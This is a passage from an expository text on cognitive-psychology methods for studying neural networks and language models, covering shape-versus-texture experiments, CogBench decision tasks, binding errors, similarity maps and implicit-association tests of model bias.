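McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, on the grounds that it takes up most of a model's training. But the five models in their main experiments had also gone through post-training. The effects of next-word prediction evidently survived it, though post-training may have weakened or strengthened them. Falck and colleagues found that the largest version of GPT-3 kept closer to the martingale property in their coin-flip experiments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They suggest that this further training may explain the difference, though the models differ in other ways too.

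o1's two stages of training lead to different predictions. Rewards for correct reasoning should make the model accurate on ciphers whatever the message, while next-word prediction should make it more accurate when the message is probable. The results partly fit both predictions, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. But almost any result between the two extremes would also have fitted. To predict how much a message's probability should still affect accuracy, a researcher would need to know how much each stage contributed, and OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training.

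Even if developers disclosed everything about an assistant's training, researchers would still have difficulty determining its objective. An assistant's rewards often come from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human ratings to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared two families of open models, Llama and Gemma. In response to positively worded prompts, Llama ranked words about agency higher, while Gemma ranked words about communion, or connection with others, higher. The difference appeared in the base models, their instruction-tuned versions and the reward models. The score that post-training is supposed to raise therefore depends partly on the reward model's pretraining. Nobody wrote that part of the objective down, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it too.

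## Controlled behavioural experiments

Experiments can narrow down how a system reaches its answers, even when its developer has not disclosed the training objective. Researchers look for inputs on which rival explanations predict different responses.

### Designing an experiment for a network

Suppose an image classifier labels photographs of zebras correctly. It may be using the animal's outline or only the stripes. More photographs of zebras can't show which, because they all contain both, but a picture of a horse with stripes could. The classifier should answer "horse" if it relies on outlines and "zebra" if it relies on stripes.

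*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) recommended controlled behavioural experiments to people who build neural networks. A researcher proposes a property that the network may be using, predicts how it would then respond to particular inputs, and creates those inputs. The property can be one that only people can judge, such as whether two objects have the same shape, so the researcher does not first have to find it in the network's weights or activations.

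The striped horse should resemble the training photographs in every other way. If it is also unusually small, or stands in a stable instead of on a savannah, an odd answer could have several causes. Experimenters therefore vary one factor and hold the others constant.

Experimenters can easily overlook the effect of the order in which options are listed. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a famous puzzle about four cards that show A, K, 4 and 7. It asks which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, which most people fail to do. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Counterbalancing, or using every order equally often, keeps experimenters from mistaking an effect of position for logical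 reasoning. Experiments on people also need counterbalancing to even out practice and fatigue, but a language model can avoid both by starting each trial in a new conversation.

Famous puzzles are also risky because a model may have read the solution during training. Experimenters can write new items or generate them with a program, and they can check how much a model recognises. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 published experiments and asked models to name the source papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases. Its answers in the experiments were not significantly closer to people's when its guess was closer to the correct title. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model could learn a study's results without being able to recall its title.

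It can also be hard to tell how many independent observations an experiment on models contains. If the randomness in a model's output is switched off, as in Binz and Schulz's experiments, the model should give the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so the evidence has to come from different questions. Different models may not be independent either, because some are related. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 language models in *CogBench*, and more than twenty were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 or derived from it. If LLaMA 2 happened to be cautious, a naive analysis might treat its caution as more than twenty independent observations.

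Mixed-effects models, also known as multilevel models, deal with this problem. A simple one looks like this:

score = β₀ + β₁ × condition + *u* + *v* + error

Here β₀ is the average score and β₁ is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The term *u* is how far a particular model, or family of models, tends to score above or below average, and *v* is the same for a particular experiment. With these terms in the equation, related observations no longer count as fully independent evidence about β₁. Wu and colleagues used such an analysis to compare how well models matched people's average answers on text and on video. The fit, measured by R², was 0.26 lower on video (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.34).

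Accuracy also leaves out a lot of information. In one of CogBench's tasks, an agent earns more the further it inflates a balloon but loses everything if the balloon pops. The largest LLaMA 2 model and its chat version got the same score, but one was extremely cautious and the other extremely reckless.

### Do image networks use shape or texture?

One question about image classifiers has gone through several rounds of experiments, and much of the disagreement comes from the pictures.

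Ritter and colleagues tested whether image networks have a shape bias similar to the one that helps children learn words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "white thing" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Children narrow down such possibilities partly by assuming that a new word applies to objects of the same shape, rather than the same colour, texture or size.

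"Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks: A Shape Bias Case Study" tested whether image classifiers match objects by shape or by colour. Each test used three images, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The network received labels for the black fork and the capo, and had to give one of those labels to the silver fork. A network called Inception chose the object with the same shape 68% of the time on photographs from a child-development laboratory, and 97% of the time on images that the researchers collected from the web.

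They then trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. All 15 were almost equally accurate, but their shape bias varied, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The bias also fluctuated during training. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for others, just as a result from one participant in a psychology study may not hold for other people.

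Ritter and colleagues had compared shape only with colour. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared shape with texture in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect local patterns across an image. The networks were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, but this could have been because they had been trained only on photographs. To get more natural-looking pictures, the researchers used a program that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. They produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

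People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that limited further processing. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For the four networks, this figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 architecture on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. This raised its preference for shape from 22% to 81%, so the texture bias did not come from the architecture alone. These results are consistent with the earlier finding, because a network can prefer texture to shape and shape to colour.

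In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that the pictures and the answer screen produced much of the difference between people and networks. The "texture" taken from a photograph often included its colours and bits of outline. It also covered the whole picture, while the shape took up only part of it. This gave texture an advantage because CNNs add up local evidence from across the picture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

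Burgert and colleagues altered photographs to weaken one kind of information at a time. They cut images into 9 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape, or into 36 tiles to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed images to reduce texture and turned them grey to remove colour. The 20 human participants chose from a list of names instead of icons. Each saw only one version of any photograph, because someone who had seen an intact boat might recognise the shuffled version. The researchers divided the versions evenly among participants, another use of counterbalancing.

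The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

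ResNet-50 with basic training was far more sensitive than people to the loss of local shape. Modern training removed much of the difference, and CLIP's sensitivity was very close to that of people. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

People and networks saw the same images, so comparing them is sound, but the comparison between shape and texture is weaker. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature remained, and found that smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling may have done more damage partly because it was a stronger treatment. They acknowledge that it also created artificial edges between tiles.

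In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People could hardly have chosen a texture they could not identify, so the 95.9% figure probably exaggerates their preference for shape.

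Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made images that contained only a shape or only a texture, and measured how highly each network ranked the correct label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Part of that drop comes from the change in the test, because the two cues don't compete in the new images.

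The experiments have measured which cue wins in a conflict, how much a network's performance falls when a cue is weaker, and how well it recognises each cue alone. The same network's results can differ across these measures. The original claim still holds for several older CNNs, which chose texture far more often than people did on one set of repainted pictures, but it does not describe newer systems well. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that training on images together with text increased shape bias even on those pictures, and Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in several large models on their own new pictures.

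### GPT-3 and CogBench

Binz and Schulz ran an early set of psychology experiments on a large language model, GPT-3. They began with 12 short written problems. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made mistakes typical of people on the other six, so all 12 answers could have come from a person.

This impression did not hold when the problems were changed slightly. One problem stated that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Later critics of theory-of-mind tests on language models made similar changes.

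Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to tasks generated by a program. They gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest version did better than chance, but it still did worse than people. It showed three of six known human biases, including a preference for certain outcomes over slightly better risky ones.

The horizon task tests exploration, which means choosing an option in order to learn about it. A participant chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which give either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. This prevents the participant's own decisions from affecting how much they know about each machine when the free choices begin. The participant then has either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six, because there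 is time to use what one learns. People do choose it more often in that case, which psychologists call directed exploration. They also choose more randomly.

GPT-3 did better than people overall, with an average loss of 2.72 points compared with always choosing the better machine, against 3.24 for people. But the score alone would not have shown that GPT-3 did no directed exploration, or that its choices did not become more random when it had more left to make.

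The two-step task separates planning from habit. A participant chooses one of two spaceships, each of which reaches its own planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time, and then looks for treasure. If the ship for planet X lands on planet Y and the participant finds treasure there, someone acting from habit will take the same ship again, while a planner will switch to the ship that usually goes to Y. In 200 simulated runs, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after this outcome, as a planner would.

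A test of causal reasoning gave GPT-3 descriptions of three substances in wine casks. If substance A causes both B and C, adding B by hand should not affect C. If B causes A, and A causes C, adding B should make C more likely. GPT-3 answered correctly about adding B in the first case but gave the same answers in the second. Testing only the first case might have suggested that GPT-3 understood cause and effect.

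CogBench consists of seven experiments on learning and decision-making, including versions of the horizon and two-step tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues scored performance and ten measures of behaviour, scaling each so that random choice was 0 and the average person was 1. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 reached human-level performance on five of the six tasks that had a performance score. Of the seven leading models they examined most closely, six did better than people on the horizon task, and most of those six explored little. None of the seven behaved like people on most of the ten measures.

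Larger models performed better and planned more in the two-step task. Models post-trained on human ratings were about 12% closer to people's overall profile than models that were not. This may not hold for later post-training methods, as Binz claims the opposite in the title of a 2026 conference talk. The researchers lacked reliable details about the closed models, which makes it harder to separate the effects of size and training.

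Asking five of the models to reason step by step improved their probability judgements by 9% on average and their planning score by 65%. Asking them to identify general principles first improved the same measures by 3% and 119%, respectively. The better prompt therefore depended on the task, though Coda-Forno and colleagues present this as an initial observation.

Newer language models can show the directed exploration that GPT-3 lacked. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on two slot-machine tasks, with and without reasoning before each choice. With two machines whose average payouts stayed the same, reasoning raised directed exploration to human levels. With four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, reasoning also increased directed exploration, but the models still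 explored less effectively than people.

*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) repeated CogBench's seven tasks on Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer directly or reason first. It tested whether elaborate prompting could make up for switching the reasoning mode off. At sufficient scale, prompting did so on probability judgements and learning from rewards, but the models still performed better with reasoning on in the balloon task and a slot-machine task with changing payouts. Researchers still use the horizon and two-step tasks, which *CogJev* (2026) includes in a set of 24.

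CogGym covers far more experiments but leaves out tasks like these, in which each trial depends on earlier choices. The best models reached an R² of 0.59 with people's average answers on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Answers from two groups of the human participants matched each other with an R² above 0.9. Unreliable human data does not seem to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

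A score like this measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, but it doesn't explain why they do or don't. Wu and colleagues found that one model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic. The match could differ a lot even between experiments from the same paper. Explaining such differences would require looking at the conditions each experiment compared, which the summary scores mostly leave out.

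### Why vision-language models confuse objects

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Declan Campbell and colleagues used this approach to investigate why models that could describe complicated photographs made mistakes when counting a few simple shapes. They based their explanation on the binding problem, which psychologists had studied in people.

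If a system has one unit each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", a red square next to a blue circle activates the same four units as a blue square next to a red circle. The active units show which features are present but not which belong together, which is known as the binding problem. It arises whenever several objects have to share the same means of representation, and one solution is to process the objects one at a time. Ku and colleagues note that handling many items at once is fast but risks interference between their features.

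People show signs of this interference when they have too little time to attend to each object. After a brief glance at a red square and a blue circle, they sometimes report seeing a red circle. Psychologists call such errors illusory conjunctions.

A model might also fail because pictures with more objects are harder to see clearly. Campbell and colleagues used several tasks in which interference and this simpler explanation predict different results.

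In visual search, the task is to say whether a target is present. A red circle among green circles is easy to find because no other object is red. A red circle among green circles and red squares is harder to find because every other object shares its colour or its shape, and only the combination is unique. As objects were added, the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed high in the easy search and fell in the hard one, so the number of objects alone does not explain the difficulty. People show a similar contrast in their response times.

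Interference also predicts, less obviously, that models should count a jumble of different colours and shapes more accurately than a row of identical shapes, even though the row is a simpler picture. This is because objects with few features in common are less likely to be confused. The models did count varied objects more accurately.

The researchers then asked the models to describe every object in a picture. They kept the number of objects the same and changed how many opportunities there were to mix up features. For example, a green triangle, a green circle and a red triangle could lead a model to report a red circle that is not there. The models made more errors when pictures had more of these combinations.

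Campbell and colleagues also tried to remove the interference. On a task that involved comparing relations between pairs of shapes, models did better when each pair came as a separate image. The theory predicts this improvement if dividing up the picture does part of what attention does for people.

The explanation is convincing because it predicts when errors increase in several tasks, including one where it predicts more errors on the simpler picture. Poor vision or a general weakness at counting would not predict the same pattern. The explanation would also have been hard to find by collecting more test scores, since those had only shown that models were good at some visual tasks and bad at others.

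The experiments do not identify which parts of a network cause the interference. Behaviour alone also cannot prove that a system handles objects in parallel, because serial and parallel systems can produce the same behaviour.

These results come from 2024 models, and it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still make the same errors. Some newer systems can examine a picture piece by piece, by enlarging parts of it or writing code to count objects. If Campbell and colleagues are right, this should reduce the errors, but a model that has to answer after processing the image only once may still make them. CogGym offers only indirect evidence. The models tested on it matched people least well on video, which may require tracking several objects at once, but Wu and colleagues note that limited perception or input length could also explain this.

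### When step-by-step reasoning does harm

Psychologists also know of tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues used these tasks to predict where written reasoning would make AI models less accurate. Written reasoning usually helps, so testing tasks at random would have been an inefficient way to look for exceptions.

They chose six tasks, and models did clearly worse with reasoning on three. In one, the participant sees example strings of letters generated by hidden rules, then judges whether new strings follow those rules. People often do this better by feel than by trying to put the rules into words. Another was to recognise a face, which people find harder after describing it. The third was to learn labels that mostly followed a simple pattern but had exceptions. Looking for a general rule makes it harder to learn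 the exceptions, which have to be memorised.

The largest drop was on the letter strings, where OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Comparing the same model with and without written reasoning controls for this better, and Liu and colleagues found that it lowered performance in such comparisons too.

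On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects. One was to choose an apartment based on a long list of facts about each option. People who deliberate may struggle to keep all those facts in mind, but a language model has them in its prompt. Other tasks depended on human experience that a model may lack, such as a feel for how objects move. A human weakness is therefore a good guide to a model's behaviour only if its cause in people also applies to the model. This may be true of the letter strings, for example, because a description in words may be a poor substitute for the pattern for both people and models.

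These results, too, are from 2024. Reasoning before an answer has since become common, so the practical question is often when to switch it off. Zhang and colleagues and Javadov and colleagues found that newer models benefited from reasoning on several decision tasks, but their findings don't cover hidden rules, faces or exceptions. It is still unknown whether the models of 2025 and 2026 do worse on those tasks when they reason first.

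### When beliefs interfere with logic

People more readily accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and more readily reject a valid one when they do not. Psychologists call this a content effect. An example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, because many things that need water are not flowers.

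To measure how believability affects judgements of validity, an experimenter needs all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. A participant's judgements should depend only on validity if it follows logic alone, and only on believability if it follows belief alone. A test containing only valid arguments with true conclusions could not distinguish these two kinds of participant. Arguments with invented words provide a further control, because nobody has beliefs about those words.

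Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used this design in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. On the card puzzle that Binz and Schulz had given to GPT-3, both did better when the rule described a familiar situation than when it was arbitrary, even though the logic was the same. People also tended to take longer on the questions that a model answered with lower confidence.

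This is a closer match than a similar average score, but it does not show that people and models reason the same way. A model trained to predict text should favour believable conclusions, for the reasons McCoy and colleagues gave for its other errors. People might favour them because they check a conclusion less carefully when they already agree with it. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing believable conclusions that are common in text with equally believable ones that are rare.

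Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested models that predate reasoning models, so their results do not establish whether the leading models of 2025 and 2026 show the same effect. Wu and colleagues report that newer models score near the maximum on several tests of mathematics, science and coding, so many of them can probably judge a short argument correctly if they check its form. They may still fail to do so when an argument comes up in ordinary conversation and the user has not asked whether it is valid. A new experiment would need to test the same arguments in both situations.

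## Similarity judgements and word associations

The experiments described so far tested existing explanations. When psychologists have no good guess about how people organise a subject, they often begin by asking people which things seem alike. They can ask a language model the same question, even if the model is closed.

The question "How similar are these two colours?" is deliberately vague about whether hue or brightness should count for more. Whoever answers has to decide, and the pattern of ratings reflects that choice. Ku and colleagues note that a full table of such ratings strongly constrains what the underlying representation can be.

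### From ratings to a map

Multidimensional scaling turns similarity ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. Suppose a researcher converts someone's ratings of four hues into dissimilarities. Neighbours on the colour wheel, such as red and yellow, have a dissimilarity of 1. The opposites, red with green and yellow with blue, have one of √2, or about 1.41.

The classical version of the method starts by squaring every dissimilarity.

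| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The researcher then double-centres the table. This means subtracting the row and column averages from each entry, adding the average of the whole table, and multiplying the result by −½. Every average here is 1, so an entry *x* becomes −½(*x* − 1).

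| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| Green | −½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | −½ | 0 | ½ |

Suppose two hues lie at points **a** and **b**, measured from the centre of the map. The squared distance between them is |**a**|² + |**b**|² − 2**a**·**b**. Double-centring removes the first two terms and leaves **a**·**b**, the result of multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The second table contains this number for every pair, and the last step is to find coordinates that produce these numbers.

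Eigenvectors provide them. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The multiplication leaves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) unchanged, so each has an eigenvalue of 1. It turns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) into all zeros, so the other two eigenvalues are 0.

Each positive eigenvalue gives the map one axis. The researcher rescales each eigenvector so that the squares of its entries add up to its eigenvalue, which puts red at (0.71, 0), yellow at (0, 0.71), green at (−0.71, 0) and blue at (0, −0.71). The four hues form a coarse colour wheel, at the corners of a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of √2.

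Other ratings would have given other shapes. If every pair of hues had a dissimilarity of 1, there would be three eigenvalues of ½, and the hues would form a triangular pyramid with no circular order. If opposites had a dissimilarity of 2 and neighbours a dissimilarity of 1, no map would fit, because yellow and blue would both have to lie exactly halfway between red and green, yet be 2 apart. Researchers can detect this problem because one eigenvalue would be negative. Real ratings are noisy and tend to give a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so researchers have to decide how many axes to keep.

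### Colour, pitch and taste in models trained on text

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, collected similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described the stimuli only in text, identifying colours by web codes such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt included three pairs with human ratings so that the models would answer with a number, and the researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair.

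The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. The highest correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The consonant correlation is better than it looks, because ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.46. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel.

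Two notes an octave apart, where one vibrates twice as fast as the other, sound more alike to Western listeners than notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings for pitch followed this pattern, falling as notes got further apart and then jumping at exactly 12 semitones, which is an octave. Scaling turned GPT-3's ratings into a spiral with one octave to each turn, so that every C lies directly above the C below it. Averaging the ratings for all pairs separated by the same interval before scaling made the spiral smoother than the raw ratings would have, but it could not have created the jump.

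GPT-3 learned from text alone, so text must contain enough information to reconstruct the spiral. It is less clear whether GPT-3 uses anything like a spiral in other tasks involving notes. The researchers collected the human pitch ratings themselves, so the models could not have memorised them. But books on music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a model could still have learned that rule and applied it to each pair. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it referred to octaves and frequency ratios.

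GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that better training on text explains most of the advantage. GPT-4's colour naming also depended on the language of the prompt. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when it named colour codes in Russian, much as Russian speakers do.

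Later studies extended the approach. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but still differed from them more than people's ratings differed from one another. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) scaled vision-language models' ratings of natural objects to test whether the models share the dimensions people use or only produce similar ratings.

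### Numbers as quantities and as strings of digits

Similarity ratings are more informative when they reveal something that textbooks would not lead us to expect. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. This takes a million comparisons, which cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

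They compared the ratings with two measures of the distance between numbers. One treats numbers as quantities and depends on their ratio, so 100 is much further from 200 than 800 is from 900. People judge numbers in roughly this way. The other treats numbers as strings of characters and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. By this measure, 100 and 200 are close because only one digit has to change, while 199 and 200 are far apart because all three do.

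The models' ratings reflected both measures. On average, the ratio measure alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, the edit measure alone 21%, and both together 73%. Writing the numbers in the prompt in the form str(100), which marks a string in programming, raised the edit measure's share to 31%, while int(100), which marks an integer, lowered it to 16%.

To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and could choose a test tube at 685 or one at 791. The second is closer in value, but the first shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8b, the smallest model, chose wrongly in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

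The test-tube experiment confirms that models can confuse the two kinds of similarity, but the ratings poorly predicted which model would do so. The edit measure explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70b's. Yet Llama-3.1-70b made far more mistakes than GPT-4o with three-digit numbers, with an error rate of 11%. GPT-4o presumably recognised that the test-tube task called for quantities, while a bare request to compare two numbers could refer to either quantities or strings of digits. Marjieh and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but expect that reasoning could change how a model arrives at its ratings.

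### Whether one map holds across tasks

If a map describes how a system organises a subject, different tasks should lead to roughly the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, checked this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

- listing and checking features, such as whether an alligator has claws
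- choosing which of two things is more like a third
- rating pairs for similarity on a seven-point scale

Among the human participants, Dutch-speaking Belgians had provided the features years earlier, and Americans did the other two tasks in English. The researchers made a map from each task, then rotated and rescaled the maps to fit one another as closely as possible. Compared in pairs, the human maps explained 96%, 84% and 72% of the variation in each other's distances.

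GPT-3's maps agreed less well with one another. The maps from its features and its three-way choices shared 72% of their variation, but the map from its similarity ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. Each map could still resemble a human one. The map from GPT-3's features, for example, explained 89% of the variation in the map from people's features. A researcher who had used only the feature task would have concluded that GPT-3 organises these concepts much as people do.

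Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts that serves many tasks, while a transformer recomputes the representation of each word from the words around it. This fits how the numbers changed with the prompt. But most of the inconsistency came from the similarity ratings, and GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The sensory study had to show its models three human ratings before they reliably gave numbers. Averaging over ten people would also have reduced the noise in the human ratings. The poor agreement may therefore partly reflect trouble producing ratings rather than unstable concepts. Suresh and colleagues tested only 30 concepts and models available by early 2023, so their study is better evidence for using several tasks than for a permanent difference between people and language models.

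### Tversky's objection

A map also requires similarity to behave like distance. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, and the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgements break both rules. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He also pointed out that Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba to the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica was not at all similar to the Soviet Union.

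Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only *a* has) − β × (features only *b* has)

Suppose someone knows three things about a small country and eight about a large one, and two of these things are true of both. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The similarity of the large country to the small one is 2 − 3 − 0.1 = −1.1. No map can reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

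Researchers can easily miss the same asymmetry in a language model. In their study of numbers, Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair, which is reasonable for making a map but removes any difference between the orders. It would be better to compare the orders before averaging. A difference might only reflect a bias towards whichever item comes first, as GPT-3 seemed to show with the four cards. Such a bias should produce about the same difference for every pair, whereas Tversky's account predicts that the difference depends on which item the model has more information about.

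The objection limits what a map can show about a network's internals. A network represents each item as a long list of numbers. The distances between these lists always obey the rules, but the network's ratings don't have to, because it computes them afresh for each prompt and may weigh different features each time. A map made from ratings therefore summarises the network's behaviour, and does so better for colours than for countries. Ku and colleagues add that similar criticisms apply to the idea that networks solve analogies by adding and subtracting these lists.

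Researchers need some way to choose between maps, lists of features and other structures, and some are trying to automate the search. Princeton University (2026) lists a talk at that year's Cognitive Science Society meeting by Daniel Lima Braga and colleagues, "Automated Discovery of Psychological Representations using Language Model Agents". Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a related system whose agents propose theories of human cognition and collect data to test them. An AI system would be a more convenient subject than people, because it can answer a million questions at little expense. But an agent that tries hundreds of structures will probably find one that fits by chance, so researchers should test that structure on ratings the agent did not use in the search.

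### An association test for language models

Similarity ratings are less useful on sensitive subjects, where post-training may have shaped the answers. Psychologists have the same problem with people who want to appear fair, so they sometimes measure associations without asking about them.

Psychologists often use reaction times to study associations. People are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, supposedly because they store flying as a fact about birds in general, which takes an extra step to reach. The implicit association test applies this idea to attitudes. Participants sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairings are reversed. Someone who is faster in the first round presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. When the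 test uses social groups, many people who endorse equality are faster when a minority group shares a key with negative words than when it shares one with positive words.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test by replacing reaction times with choices. A typical prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

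bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

The score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, −1 if every choice goes against it, and about 0 if the choices are random. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and the reverse to "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

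The researchers tested eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the LLaMA family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They report bias on 19 of the 21, with the strongest effects for race. For example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Contrary to the expected direction, the models associated gay people with positive words. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) count 15 stereotypes on which the earlier study found consistent bias in the expected direction.

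GPT-4 seemed almost free of bias when asked directly. It rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". On questions that invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, it said so 98% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to assign one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models refused about 20% of these decisions but none of the word associations, so the association test avoided the refusals they had learned in post-training.

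The format probably exaggerates the bias. A model that has to give one workshop to each person cannot express a weak preference or none. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities. The words in a list are also not chosen independently. Once a model has written "white" after three positive words, it is most likely to continue the pattern, so eight out of eight in one list is weaker evidence than eight separate answers would be.

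### A hidden attitude or the statistics of text

Ku and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to hide their true representations, which indirect tests such as word associations may expose. An alternative explanation is that "Julia" occurs with "wedding" more often than "Ben" does in text, and that a model trained to predict text has learned this.

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Many used to think the implicit association test measured unconscious prejudice. Apsel and Jones describe growing support for the view that it measures associations absorbed from the environment, whatever the person believes. Simple programs that only track which words occur together show many of the same associations, and nobody would say they have attitudes.

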